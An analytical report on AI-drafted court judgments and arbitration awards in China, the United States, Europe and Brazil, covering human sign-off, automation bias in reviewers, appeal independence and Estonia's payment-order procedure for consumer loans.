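Senior judges have repeated the rule as the tools have spread. In September 2025 Liu Guixiang, a judge of the top court, said that humans must make final decisions and warned of bias, opacity and privacy leaks (Yoo, *Chinese Supreme Court judge says AI efficient in assisting courts*, 2025). In March 2026 the court's president, Zhang Jun, told the national legislature that AI must only assist and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility (Caixin, *Two Sessions*, 2026).

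The most specific recent limits on courts' use of AI are local. Shenzhen's court published guidelines on 21 April 2026 that forbid using AI to issue rulings or final decisions, training it on unverified data, or connecting it to components without adequate security controls. AsiaNews' *In Shenzhen, AI improves court performance by 50 per cent* (2026) also reports that China has no uniform national standards, so each court must develop its own solutions. Zhao's *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* reports that the top court issued national guidance on AI on 7 September 2026, but that it concerns lawsuits about AI, such as those over deepfakes.

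The national rule establishes who is responsible for a ruling, but it is much harder to tell from the rule how much of the file that person has to read. Familiar words can also mislead foreign readers. Lim and Akdemir (*Same Words, Different Worlds*, 2026) compare courts in China with those in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, and argue that terms such as "transparency" and "fairness" hide quite different interpretations and practices.

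### From filing to signature in Shenzhen

Shenzhen's assistant is the best documented of the drafting systems. It covers 85 steps in civil, administrative and criminal cases. The fullest official description comes from Hong Kong, where the Legislative Council Secretariat's *深圳市使用人工智能輔助政務情況* (2025) prepared legislators for a visit to the court. If the plumber sued his customer in Shenzhen, the case would go roughly like this:

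1. **Filing.** The software helps check whether the claim meets the conditions for registering a case.
2. **Reading the file.** It sorts the invoice, the emails and the photographs into a structured form that the judge can read more quickly.
3. **Hearing.** It analyses the case, supplies relevant rules and prepares an outline for the hearing. During the hearing it records what both sides say and points out gaps or contradictions. Fu Luqi, a senior judge, told Xinhua that in one loan case it noticed inconsistencies in the agreements and interest rates, which led to further questions.
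4. **Decision.** The software lists doubtful points for the judge to settle. The judge decides who wins and how much the customer pays.
5. **Drafting.** The model writes the judgment from that result and the key facts that the judge has confirmed.
6. **Revision and signature.** The judge corrects the draft and takes responsibility for it.

The order of the last three steps matters most. Liu and Li (2024), in *How do judges use large language models?*, studied the Shenzhen system and found the same sequence, in which the judge makes an initial decision, the model writes reasons for it, and the judge revises them. This is better than having the machine propose the winner, because the judge has to reach a view before seeing a draft.

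But if the judge thinks the customer should pay 600 of the 900, the model will explain why 600 is right, and it would probably have explained 900 or 300 just as fluently. This removes a check, because a judge who writes the reasons may discover halfway through that they do not hold up. Liu and Li therefore suggest that the system may amplify errors by reinforcing what the judge already believed. The risk is plausible but not established, since their experiment with real judges gave mixed evidence.

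The Shenzhen court's public statistics omit how much judges change the drafts, which would be the most informative figure about sign-off there. The Secretariat's fact sheet gives a total of 160,000 drafts by March 2025, but not how many of them judges altered, or whether they altered the result or only the wording. It also says the system can record corrections as they happen, so the court may well have the data.

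### What the court's own figures show

Most of the evidence that the system works consists of claims by the court or reports that repeat them.

| Measure | Claim | When |
|---|---|---|
| Time to prepare a document | Less than five minutes instead of an hour | 2024 |
| Use in civil, commercial and administrative cases | 95% of cases | Late 2024 |
| Files that the system helped judges read | 170,000 | By March 2025 |
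| Average time to close a case | 38 days shorter | By March 2025 |
| Appeal rate | Down 24% | By March 2025 |
| Cases per judge | 744, up 249 | 2025 |

The headline claim that judges handled 50 per cent more cases comes from the last row, which implies 495 cases per judge in 2024. Late that year, Xinhua reported a normal load of nearly 600, based on 700,000 cases and 1,173 judges. Measured against 600, the rise is about 24 per cent. The two figures may count different kinds of case or judge, but outsiders cannot tell which rise is correct without the definitions.

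The 95 per cent claim has a similar problem. Shenzhen's courts closed 87,000 civil and commercial cases between July and September 2024. At that pace they would have closed about 260,000 in the system's first nine months, but the system helped read 170,000 files, about two-thirds as many. Use may have grown quickly towards the end of that period, or "use" may include much lighter help than reading a file.

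Even if the figures are correct, they do not show that the software caused the improvement, because the court offers no comparison with similar courts that lacked the system over the same period. A change in the mix of cases, or pressure on judges to close more of them, could have contributed. Speed also does not show that judges decided cases carefully. A judge who finishes 744 cases over 250 working days finishes about three a day, which leaves under three hours per case to read the file, hold the hearing, reach a decision and draft it. This may be enough, since many cases are simple and judges have clerks, but the workload would make it tempting to skim.

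National figures are even harder to interpret. According to the 2023 report that Sprick cites, 98 per cent of courts were using generative AI, but by March 2026 the Shenzhen programme had reached only 23 courts in 11 provinces. The first figure must therefore include uses far short of drafting judgments. The top court had earlier claimed that AI had a role in every verdict and had cut judges' workload by more than a third, according to Chen in *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system*.

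On LawBench, an independent public test of Chinese legal AI, models did very well at predicting sentences and calculating criminal damages, but much worse at citing the right article of a law or applying it accurately. Sprick, who reports these results, notes that the LawBench score of Faxin, the top court's model, is not available and that it is unclear how the court tested it.

Zheng (2025), in *科技企业参与人工智能司法应用及其规制*, argues that private companies that build and maintain court software also become, in effect, data processors, controllers of procedure and participants in adjudication. He wants rules that limit their role and set technical standards.

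### Choosing from a list

*Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* (Luo, 2026), which draws on fieldwork, suggests that some courts use drafting software quite differently from Shenzhen. Luo found experimental systems that draft whole opinions from preset templates, including the facts, reasoning and verdict. Judges in one court in Jiangsu province called their platform "multiple-choice justice" because it left them little room to add their own views before finalising a ruling.

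Both arrangements appear to satisfy the national rule, since a judge signs each judgment and is responsible for it. In Shenzhen, officials say the judge decides the case and the model writes the justification. In the Jiangsu court, the software supplies the possible outcomes, so automation bias can affect the result itself.

Liu and Li expect the sequence they saw in Shenzhen to remain stable whatever AI can do, because judges bear the responsibility. The Jiangsu account is a reason to doubt this. Judges who bear the responsibility may fear blame and so prefer the software's answer. Sprick thinks the software's answer will be most attractive in politically sensitive cases and difficult value judgments, where sharing the responsibility is comforting.

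In Luo's account, litigants also reported that keyword-based filing systems may reject complex or unusual claims. A litigant whose claim is rejected this way has no judgment to appeal against, much like Mr Tammer with the Estonian police website.

His evidence comes from a short summary that does not give the number of courts or judges he studied, and one phrase from Jiangsu may not describe the whole province, let alone the country. Still, he spoke to people who use the systems, and the courts' own statistics cannot replace their accounts.

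### Warnings about unusual rulings

The warning systems raise a different issue, because they act after a judge has reached a decision. The Diplomat (2019) described a function that some courts were then testing, mainly in criminal cases. If a judgment differed significantly from those in similar cases, the software alerted the judge's superiors so that they could start supervising the judge. Luo found that judges now have to justify deviations to court leaders before they can proceed, and that some platforms propose corrections automatically. One provincial high court described the change as a move "from person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person".

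A warning of this kind pushes judges to conform even if nobody ever punishes them, because departing from the average means writing an explanation to a superior in the middle of a heavy caseload. The effect may also grow over time. Each ruling that a judge moves towards the average goes into the database and narrows the range of past results, so a smaller departure can trigger the next warning. Where past defendants mostly stayed silent, the average reflects what claimants asked for.

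There are good reasons for the warnings, however. A borrower can fairly complain if two judges in the same building apply different interest rates to the same contract. Checks that run without a request can also help people who would never appeal. The Shanghai High People's Court's *上海“数字法院”（二期）-数助办案子系统建设项目采购需求*, a tender document for the second phase of the city's "digital court", lists more than a hundred such checks. Some would catch plain mistakes, such as awarding funeral costs twice or failing to deduct time already spent in custody from a sentence. One would look for gambling debts that a claimant has disguised as private loans, which an absent defendant could not point out.

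Others on the list concern discretion, such as the amount of damages in patent cases or whether to suspend a sentence for assault. An unusual result in these matters may be a mistake, or the judge may have noticed something unusual about the case. The software cannot distinguish the two because it can measure only how far a ruling departs from others. A court that wanted the benefits without the pressure could keep the first kind of check for all cases and send warnings of the second kind only to the judge.

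Scholars disagree about whether control over judges is a side effect of smart courts or part of their purpose. Stern, Liebman and colleagues, in *Automating Fairness?*, treat China as a caution for other countries, because enthusiasm for governing by algorithm could become intertwined with attacks on judges' authority. They also ask whether standardising rulings makes them fair. Papagianneas (2023), in *Automating Intervention in Chinese Justice*, argues that the reform also aims to restructure accountability and power within the courts, and that automation helps to codify political supervision. His dissertation, *Smart courts, smart justice?*, traces this to a conviction that technology can turn the administration of justice into a real science, a view that makes a judge's departure from the pattern look like an error to correct.

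Both arguments are about institutions, and neither includes a count of how many judges changed a ruling after a warning, which only the courts could supply.

Users may care less about control than about cost and delay. *How Technology is Changing Justice in China*, in Judicature International, describes Li and Chen's survey of roughly 1,000 internet users and their interviews with over 100 people seeking legal aid. They concluded that the technology was easing backlogs and giving litigants cheaper options. Their original article appeared in 2020, before courts had language models that draft judgments.

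### Appealing to a court with the same software

Shenzhen's Intermediate Court supervises and guides the city's district courts, and it also built the system that assists their judges. A party who loses in a district court therefore appeals to the court that built the first judge's assistant. This makes the appeal judges less likely to start from a different reading of the file, though it does not make them biased.

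Shanghai's tender document describes software for the high court, the intermediate courts and the basic courts. In a civil or commercial appeal, it would summarise the original claims, the facts found, the reasoning and the result from the first judgment. It would also list the disputed issues, using that judgment and the appeal papers. The appeal judge could edit all of this and click through from a summary to the original documents. The tender specifies a system to be built, and gives little indication of how judges will use it.

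A hypothetical example shows why separate reading matters. Suppose a judge who reads a whole file overlooks the decisive email in one case out of twenty. Two judges who read the file separately, and whose oversights are unrelated, will both miss it in one case out of four hundred. If both rely on a summary that omits the email in one case out of twenty, they will both miss it that often, and the appeal adds nothing on that point. The appellant can improve the odds by telling the second judge about the email, but only if they know the first judge overlooked it, which a smoothly written judgment may not reveal.

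An appeal can also be less independent if the higher court was involved in the original ruling. The Jamestown Foundation's *Automation and Digitalization of Justice in China's Smart Court Systems* describes a platform in the city of Yibin that flags certain cases to a higher court. A person there looks at the case and, if it needs further supervision, the higher court guides the lower one through the system. If the loser then appeals to that higher court, its judges may be reviewing a ruling that their colleagues helped to shape. Catching an error early is good for the parties, but in practice they would have something closer to one level of court than two.

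Luo concludes that appeals are becoming less meaningful because first rulings already carry the weight of "algorithmic legitimacy". This could explain the 24 per cent fall in the appeal rate that Shenzhen claims, but better rulings or a larger share of simple cases could explain it equally well. Neither the fall nor the low number of court challenges in British Columbia shows whether the unchallenged rulings were right.

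Outsiders can read many Chinese judgments in the public database, but these do not show which sentences a model wrote, which outcome it first proposed, or what its summary left out. A court has the files, so it could ask judges to decide a random sample of unappealed cases again without the system.

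## Awards and judgments drafted by AI and approved by a person

In China's smart courts a judge signs what the software drafts, but outsiders cannot see how closely the judge has read it. The American Arbitration Association, a private body, has published its procedure for AI-drafted rulings in more detail. In arbitration, the parties agree that a private arbitrator will decide their dispute instead of a court. The arbitrator's ruling, called an award, binds them, and a court can enforce it like a judgment. Since November 2025 the association has offered an "AI Arbitrator", which drafts the award for a human arbitrator to approve. It began with construction disputes that can be decided on documents alone and has since opened to other commercial disputes of that kind.

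### How a case moves through the AI Arbitrator

Suppose a roofer claims $40,000 from a building owner who says the roof leaks. Both must agree to the process, in their contract or after the dispute starts. The steps and deadlines come from the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) and the description on its website, *AI Arbitrator*.

| Step | What the software does | What people do | Time allowed |
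|---|---|---|---|
| Filing | Confirms receipt and notifies the owner | The roofer files the claim and pays $2,500 | – |
| Response | – | The owner agrees to the process and answers briefly | 10 business days |
| Submissions | Summarises each side's claims, exhibits and legal sources | The roofer submits, the owner answers, the roofer replies, and they check the summaries | 10 business days for each submission |
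| Appointment | Picks an arbitrator from the association's list | The arbitrator discloses conflicts of interest, and either side can object | Not fixed |
| Feedback | Writes a summary of the whole case, with a timeline and the main issues | Both sides comment | Not fixed |
| Analysis and award | Analyses each issue and drafts an award with brief reasons | The arbitrator edits the issues, comments on the analysis, then approves, edits or rewrites the draft | 5 business days after the deadline for feedback |

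The fee covers administration and the human arbitrator. The roofer gets it back only if the owner refuses the process. The dispute then goes to ordinary arbitration if their contract provides for it. A counterclaim costs the owner another $2,500. The scheme would not suit the plumber in Tallinn, because the fee is more than twice his bill.

The American Arbitration Association has already tightened its rule on consent. Under its *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025), the timetable for submissions started once the owner's deadline for answering had passed. Read literally, this could have drawn an owner who never opened the email into arbitration. Since February 2026, the timetable has started only after the owner agrees.

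Here the arbitrator settles which questions matter and the software then proposes the answers, whereas in Shenzhen the judge decides who wins before the model writes. The association tells users on its website that the tool "does not make case decisions on its own", but under the rules both parties consent to a "preliminary decision" by the software, which the arbitrator reviews and finalises. The 2026 version of the rules added "revising as needed" to the arbitrator's task, although the arbitrator could already rewrite the draft under the earlier version.

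After the award, a party has ten business days to request correction of clerical or arithmetical errors. The arbitrator cannot reconsider the merits, and the rules provide no appeal. The human review before signature is therefore the loser's only full check, unless the parties chose at the start to make the award advisory.

### Claimed savings and actual cases

The association expects the AI Arbitrator to finish in 30 to 45 days a case that would take a human arbitrator 60 to 75. Law firms and journalists have repeated these numbers widely, but Akin's *International Arbitration* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes the shorter time as a projection. The association also claims that its cases finish 20 to 25 per cent faster, which is inconsistent with that estimate. Cutting 60–75 days to 30–45 would save 40 to 50 per cent, while a cut of 20 to 25 per cent would leave 45 to 60 days.

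The timetable also makes the faster claim of 30 to 45 days look optimistic. If both sides use all the time they have, the response and the three submissions take 40 business days, or eight weeks, before the arbitrator starts on the draft. Parties can finish within 45 days only if they file early, which the software does not require.

*Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* attributes even the more modest percentages to early testing. The American Arbitration Association published them in October 2025, before the launch, so they did not come from finished cases. Its website now calls them "early results" but doesn't give the number of cases. The only published count is in Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), which reports that the tool had produced no awards by March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. An intellectual property lawyer writing on Mondaq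 doubts that many will, since he cannot recall a dispute in more than twenty years in which both parties wanted to arbitrate at all.

The association has since launched a simulator that gives a party a non-binding prediction based on its own documents, hoping to ease scepticism. Because the prediction leaves out the other side's documents, it may make the party too confident.

### How closely the arbitrator reads

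The rules impose a general duty to be diligent and act in good faith, but set no minimum for the review. An arbitrator could read only the draft and sign it without breaking them. The association promises that an experienced arbitrator, trained to oversee the software, checks each output for logic, fairness and legal soundness. The lawyer on Mondaq found no firm guidance on how thorough that check must be, and asked what would happen to it once the volume of cases made it routine.

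The money and the deadline both limit how much an arbitrator can read. According to *All rise for JudgeGPT* (Feiner, 2026), the arbitrator in an ordinary arbitration of this kind starts with perhaps hundreds of pages of documents, while the AI Arbitrator supplies summaries with the parties' comments. If half of the $2,500 went to an arbitrator who charged $400 an hour, it would buy about three hours, but reading a 200-page file at two minutes a page takes nearly seven. Reading it all would also use up much of the time that the software is meant to save.

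A losing party who suspects that the arbitrator approved the AI's draft without properly reviewing it has almost no way to confirm this. The parties never see the software's analysis of the issues or its draft, so they cannot compare the draft with the award. They also agree not to call the arbitrator as a witness in any later lawsuit. Schwartz's proposal for California discovery disputes would at least show both sides the draft.

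Feiner reports one reassurance from the association about quality, its claim that a human arbitrator is about as likely to disagree with the AI's judgment as with another human's. The claim would be more convincing with figures and an account of how the association measured disagreement. If the arbitrators had already seen the AI's answer, automation bias would have lowered the disagreement rate. A model can also repeat the same mistake in every case with the same clause, whereas the mistakes of arbitrators who disagree tend to vary from case to case.

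Limiting the tool to documents removes some hard questions because it excludes cases that depend on witness testimony or credibility (Mayer Brown, 2025). Mayer Brown also quotes the association's Svetlana Gitman, who said the system is "designed to replicate a human judgment". But documents can contradict each other as flatly as witnesses do. For example, the roofer's site report might record a dry ceiling while the owner's email of the same day describes a puddle.

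### Drafting tools in public bodies

In Nevada, the AI drafting happens within the human appeal. People refused unemployment benefit can appeal to a referee, who holds a hearing and writes a decision. Todd Feathers reported in Gizmodo in 2024 that the state had agreed to pay Google about $1.4 million for a system in which a language model reads the hearing transcript and drafts a recommendation for the referee. Officials promised that a person would review every draft, but a legal aid worker replied that the state would save the time it hoped for only if the review was cursory. Courts hearing a further challenge generally accept the referee's findings of fact, so a mistake about what the claimant said at the hearing could survive every later stage.

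The local court in Frankfurt has tested a much narrower tool, called Frauke, on claims for compensation after delayed or cancelled flights, which arrive by the thousand. Frauke picks out data such as the flight and the length of the delay, and assembles a judgment from passages that judges wrote for earlier cases. The judge decides the outcome, including whether to accept the airline's usual defence that extraordinary circumstances caused the delay. EU law fixes the compensation by distance, mostly at 250, 400 or 600 euros, so checking the sum takes seconds. Because people wrote the passages, the tool has little opportunity to invent a fact, though a judge in a hurry can still choose a passage that does not fit.

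Taiwan's Judicial Yuan, which runs the courts there, went further in 2023. It presented a language model that would draft criminal judgments in common cases such as drunk driving and helping fraudsters, for instance by lending them a bank account. The model worked from case papers such as the indictment, so the first draft a judge read would probably follow the prosecutor's account. After lawyers and civil groups objected, the Judicial Yuan put off the launch.

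Brazil allows the practice and regulates it. The country has about 80 million pending cases, and its judges issue an average of nine decisions per working day, according to figures that Briggs cites. In an eight-hour day, that leaves 53 minutes for each decision, including hearings and reading. Resolution 615 of March 2025 gives strong preference to tools that courts provide. Judges may use commercial chatbots, but they are then personally responsible for everything in the decision and generally may not enter confidential material into the chatbot. Anyone using either kind of tool must take training first.

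Briggs notes that no equivalent liability attaches to the approved tools. This is a sensible way to steer judges towards safer software, but it also gives them less reason to check what that software writes. Brazil requires an automatic record of AI use, even when the ruling does not mention it. A court could use this record to find out later which judgments began as AI drafts, but a record of use alone would not show how long the judge spent on each draft.

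### What the courts have and have not decided

Two American cases raised the question of whether a ruling is still valid if its human author let a chatbot make the decision, but neither court answered it.

In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a consumer asked a federal court in California to cancel an award by one of the association's arbitrators. He argued that the arbitrator had exceeded his authority by merging claims without consent and by using ChatGPT to decide the dispute. The case predates the AI Arbitrator, and the parties had not agreed to any use of AI. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the petition in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction, because it raised no question of federal law and the sum in dispute fell short of $75,000. The court did not rule on whether the arbitrator had used ChatGPT to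 decide the dispute, or whether doing so would have invalidated the award.

Even if a court did reach the question, the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 would give it few grounds for overturning the award. Judges can do so if the arbitrator exceeded his powers, committed misconduct or showed bias, but they generally cannot examine the reasoning. David Horton, a law professor at UC Davis, told Bloomberg he doubted that an invented citation alone would be enough. The argument that the arbitrator exceeded his powers would be even weaker under the AI Arbitrator's rules, because both parties have agreed to a preliminary decision by software. Akin warns that in a foreign court the loser might argue that an award drafted by AI was not "made by arbitrators", as the main international treaty on enforcing awards requires, or that it violates that country's public policy.

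In *Phillips v. Parlade* (2026), the plaintiff sued a Nevada state judge, claiming that she had handed her decision over to AI completely. Judges are normally immune from such lawsuits, but he argued that a ruling without human judgment was not a judge's act and fell outside her jurisdiction. The federal judge, Gloria Navarro, applied the usual test for a judicial act, which considers whether judges ordinarily do such things and whether this judge was acting officially, in chambers and in one of her own cases. Deciding a pending case plainly qualifies, so Navarro dismissed the suit. Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* stresses that Navarro did not find that the state judge had used AI or that judges may do so. The plaintiff could still appeal in the state courts or file a disciplinary complaint.

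Like the Italian appeal court in the Oristano case, both courts disposed of the matter without finding out how much the human had read. California's legislature has considered a more direct rule. SB 574, which the state Senate passed unanimously in January 2026, would forbid arbitrators to delegate any part of their decision-making to generative AI, or to let it replace their independent analysis of the facts, the law and the evidence. Puri, a mediator and former judge, thinks the bill would make the AI Arbitrator virtually unusable in California (*AI in ADR*, 2026). The bill would have to survive a challenge under the federal act, which Horton thinks a complete ban could fail to do. A breach would also be hard to prove as long as the parties may not question the arbitrator.

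### Starting from a draft instead of the file

In the roof dispute, the software's draft finds that the owner accepted the work on 3 March and cites a signed form. An arbitrator who checks the citation opens the form, sees the signature and moves on. On 5 March the owner emailed the roofer about water on the floor, but the draft doesn't mention the email, so the arbitrator has no prompt to look for it. An arbitrator who had started with the file would have read the email before forming any view of the case.

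A reviewer is therefore much better at catching false statements than omissions. The draft also affects how the reviewer reads the documents they do open. After reading a coherent account in which the owner accepted the roof, the arbitrator may see the email as a late excuse.

The owner's right to comment on the summaries helps with this problem and is the best feature of the AI Arbitrator. The owner knows which email matters and will notice if it is missing. But if the summary includes the email and the analysis gives it no weight, the owner finds out only from the award.

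Judges are susceptible to anchoring, the pull of a starting value on a later estimate. Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001), in *Inside the Judicial Mind*, gave 167 US federal magistrate judges a description of a serious injury and asked what damages they would award. Half of them first had to rule on a plainly hopeless motion claiming that the case was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court to hear it. Those judges awarded $882,000 on average, 29 per cent less than the $1,249,000 awarded by the rest, although the motion contained no information about the injury. A draft award for $22,000 is a more persuasive anchor because it comes with reasons.

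### How many errors reviewers catch

Feiner reports that in 2025 at least two US federal judges had to admit that their court orders contained facts made up by generative AI. These cases show that judges sometimes approve drafts with errors, but nobody can work out how often without knowing how many drafts judges corrected. To measure the rate, researchers have to plant errors in drafts and count how many get through.

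Evidence from judges is limited. Liu and Li's experiment with Chinese judges gave mixed results. The clearest measurements come from studies of doctors, who also make reasoned decisions based on a file and sign them.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast X-rays alongside a suggestion that supposedly came from AI. The researchers made the suggestion wrong for 12 images. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at all levels of experience chose the correct category about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right in 20 per cent of cases, those with moderate experience in 25 per cent and the most experienced in 45 per cent.

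Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a trial in Pakistan that is closer to a drafted ruling because it used a language model. They gave 44 doctors six written cases with diagnostic advice from the model, and put errors into the advice on three cases for half of the doctors. These doctors scored 73 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 85 per cent for those with sound advice. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to assess its output critically. This result is discouraging for Brazil and the American Arbitration Association, which both rely on training.

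The effect of time pressure is unclear. Rosbach and colleagues (2024) had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice, which was sometimes wrong. The advice improved their estimates overall, but in 7 per cent of cases it led them to change a correct estimate. Time pressure did not make this happen more often, though it seemed to make the resulting errors worse. With 28 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect on frequency. The tasks also took far less time than reviewing an arbitration file, where an arbitrator on a short deadline may not open every document.

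None of these percentages carries over directly to courts. Radiologists have no opposing party to point out what the software missed. But they classify an image in minutes, whereas court files are longer and the right answer is often open to argument, so reviewers may do worse there.

### Countermeasures

The pathologists kept their correct answers far more often than the radiologists did. The studies differ in too many ways for a firm comparison, but one difference is that the pathologists committed to an estimate before seeing the advice. A court could copy this by having the judge record a provisional result, with two or three sentences of reasons, before the software shows its draft. Shenzhen's procedure includes part of this, although its judges have already read the file in the form the software gave it.

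*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this kind of obstacle with 199 participants. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's recommendation, some had to ask for it, and some had to wait for it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong recommendations more than showing an explanation did. Participants also liked the most helpful designs least, so a court that buys software to please overworked judges may not choose them. The participants were online volunteers, and the effect could fade among professionals who use a system every day.

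The American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026), a survey with the legal research company Jus Mundi, found that arbitration professionals who regularly use AI trust it significantly more than those who do not. Regular users may have learned when it is reliable, they may have stopped noticing its mistakes, or they may have trusted it before they took it up. Briggs shares Lord Sales's worry that judges who mostly review drafts may lose some of their skill.

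A court or arbitration body could test its reviewers by occasionally adding a draft with a known error to their normal workload and stopping it before it reached the parties. Airport security staff are tested in a similar way, with images of weapons that are not in the bag. The share of planted errors that reviewers caught would be more informative than the share of drafts they changed, because few changes can mean either good drafts or careless reviewers.

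## Payment orders that stand unless the debtor objects

An arbitrator must approve an AI-drafted award, though she may read it carelessly. A payment order requires even less human review, because a judge considers the claim only if the debtor objects in time. European courts issue thousands of these orders, and they are the existing procedure most like a machine ruling that stands unless the loser appeals.

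Payment orders are an imperfect comparison for machine rulings. A debtor can stop a payment order with a one-sentence objection, whereas appealing a machine ruling would probably take more effort. But someone who had already defended the claim would be more likely to appeal than the average debtor is to object.

### From application to order in Estonia

Suppose the plumber in Tallinn uses this procedure to claim his 900 euros. The European e-Justice Portal's *European payment order* describes the Estonian rules. He applies online through e-File, the state's portal for court documents. The 8,000-euro limit includes interest, and the interest and other extras may not exceed the main debt. He briefly describes the job and the evidence he could produce in a lawsuit, but he doesn't have to attach the evidence. A single department in the town of Haapsalu handles applications from the whole country.

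Software there produces the documents, while staff deal with jurisdiction and service. They must refuse an application that falls outside the procedure, for example because the debt is not yet due or the debtor is bankrupt. An assistant judge, a court official with narrower powers than a judge, can make the order.

The customer receives a proposal for payment and has 15 days to object, or 30 if she receives it abroad. She can use the attached form or write her own note, and she doesn't have to give reasons. Her objection moves the case to ordinary proceedings, unless the plumber asked in advance for it to be dropped if she objected. If she admits owing 600 of the 900 euros, the court orders her to pay the 600 and hears the dispute about the rest.

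If she neither pays nor objects, the court makes the order and the plumber can take it straight to a bailiff. She then has 15 days to appeal, but only on narrow grounds. She can show that the papers reached her late through no fault of her own, that something beyond her control stopped her from objecting, or that the court seriously breached the procedure's rules. She can also argue that the claim is clearly unfounded, but only if it would fail even on the facts the plumber gave, so photographs of a leaking pipe would not help her.

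The Supreme Court of Estonia's *Constitutional judgment 3-2-1-75-14* (2015) shows that even a short delay in objecting can lead to a payment order. A company claimed 950 euros, plus late interest, from a woman who lived in Finland. She received the proposal on 28 June 2013, and her objection reached the court on 31 July, two days after the deadline. The court told her she could apply for more time if she paid a security, but she argued that Estonian courts had no jurisdiction over her. In November an assistant judge ordered her to pay 1,221.91 euros.

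A judge and then an appeal court rejected her appeal without giving reasons, as the law allowed. Some Supreme Court judges doubted that the constitution permitted rulings without reasons when the law also barred any further appeal, but the full court dismissed her case in April 2015. In nearly two years of proceedings, no court had examined whether she owed the money.

### How many debtors object

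*Procedural statistics for district, administrative and circuit courts in 2025* (Luha, 2026) gives the results of all 34,866 payment order applications that the Estonian courts dealt with in 2025.

| Outcome in 2025 | Debts | Child maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| Court made the order | 21,451 (63%) | 397 (43%) |
| Case moved to ordinary proceedings | 7,497 (22%) | 344 (37%) |
| Case closed | 4,236 (12%) | 179 (19%) |
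| Court refused the application | 750 (2%) | 12 (1%) |

These figures do not count objections directly, so the nearest substitute is the share of debt cases that moved to ordinary proceedings, which was 22 per cent. Some creditors ask for the case to end if the debtor objects, and those cases presumably appear as closed. If every closed debt case had ended with an objection, the share would be 35 per cent. Some cases may also have moved to ordinary proceedings without an objection, for instance because the court could not deliver the papers. A reasonable guess is that between a fifth and a third of debtors objected.

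That is far more than the one in 60 or so small claims decisions at British Columbia's tribunal that led to an application for judicial review. The Canadian parties, unlike the debtors, had already had a ruling from a person, but the gap is still what one would expect if people use a remedy more when it is free and needs no explanation. The figures don't show whether the right people object. Some debtors who owe the money object to gain time, and some of the 21,451 who received an order may have had a good defence that they never raised.

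### Loans that nobody had checked

Consumer loans exposed the main weakness of the procedure. Estonian law requires a lender to gather information about a borrower's income, other debts and regular household expenses, and to refuse the loan unless it is convinced the borrower can repay. According to *Consumer Creditworthiness Assessment* (Tarvis, 2025), a lender that breaks this rule can charge only the interest rate set by law, which is not very high, and no other fees. Otherwise, the total yearly cost of a consumer loan can reach 47.04 per cent.

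On 24 November 2023 the Supreme Court ruled that courts must check compliance with this duty in every type of procedure, even if the borrower does not mention it. The payment order department could not do this because it had neither the loan contract nor the borrower's income records. It could only compare a claim's figures with legal limits. Since 2018 the law has excluded a consumer claim from the procedure if the late interest is more than three times the statutory rate, or if the loan costs more than the legal maximum. But a loan can be within both limits even when the borrower has no means of repaying it.

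The courts took about a year and a half to act on the ruling. In May 2025 they and the payment order department agreed to temporarily stop processing consumer credit claims. Kai Härmand, who heads the civil division of Harju District Court, told ERR News that lenders were lending to people who should not get loans and that, by continuing, the courts were "just creating more debtors". According to ERR News' *Suspension of payment order processing challenges quick loan business model*, another judge there, Maris Juha, said she saw lenders every day who justified a loan because the monthly payments came to less than half of the borrower's income. That calculation ignores the borrower's other expenses.

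This greatly reduced the number of cases. The courts received 31,120 payment order applications in 2025, 34.3 per cent fewer than in 2024. They decided 58.0 per cent fewer consumer credit claims than in 2023, and Luha attributes the overall fall in decisions to these claims. If they account for the whole fall, the courts decided about 33,000 consumer credit claims in 2023, roughly three-fifths of all payment order cases, and about 14,000 in 2025. The courts still decided some of these claims in 2025 partly because the halt came in May. Lenders may also have kept using the procedure for smaller sums, since Tarvis says they could claim at most the statutory interest after May.

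Most of the missing claims did not turn into lawsuits that year. Payment order applications fell by about 16,000, while new civil cases of all kinds rose by only about 2,300. Lenders may have been waiting for a change in the law or preparing to sue later. Some may have decided that a claim was not worth bringing if a judge would review it.

### The lenders' reply

Argo Virkebau, who runs the group that owns the debt collector Julius Inkasso, argued that the halt would hurt debtors, because a lawsuit costs them about 20 times as much in fees as a payment order. "The client has a debt, the debt remains," he said. He also expected years of delay and ten times the work for his company. Statistics from 2025 partly support his prediction of delay. A payment order took 60 days on average that year, and a lawsuit that a court decided on its merits took 385.

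His claim that the debt remains is only partly right. If the lender did not check the borrower properly, the borrower must still repay the loan but does not owe most of the interest or any of the fees. Jonna Pechter, the head of the lender Bigbank, accepted this. She predicted that many quick lenders would recover only the sum they had lent, and that lending without asking for documents would disappear.

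The cost argument is stronger, and it applies to any borrower who considers objecting. If the lender never checked the income of the borrower who owes 500 euros plus 400 in interest and fees, an objection could save him most of the 400. In the Finnish case the fee and expenses for the payment order came to 65 euros. On that figure and Virkebau's estimate, losing a lawsuit would cost him 1,300 euros, 1,235 more than staying silent. He would have to be about 75 per cent sure of winning for the objection to be worth the risk. His chances may well be that good, since the lender must prove it made the checks, but few borrowers know this.

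The justice minister, Liisa Pakosta, said she wanted to stop lenders who break the rules from collecting. A government bill of 25 June 2025 would change the procedure so that creditors could not use it to claim excessive sums from consumers.

### What EU law requires of the court

The Estonian judges were also responding to a line of rulings by the EU's Court of Justice, whose interpretations of EU law bind national courts. The rulings mostly concern a 1993 directive under which an unfair standard term in a consumer contract does not bind the consumer. Consumers often do not know this, so the Court first allowed national judges to raise the point themselves and later required them to. It then had to decide whether this duty also applies in a procedure designed to avoid examining the contract.

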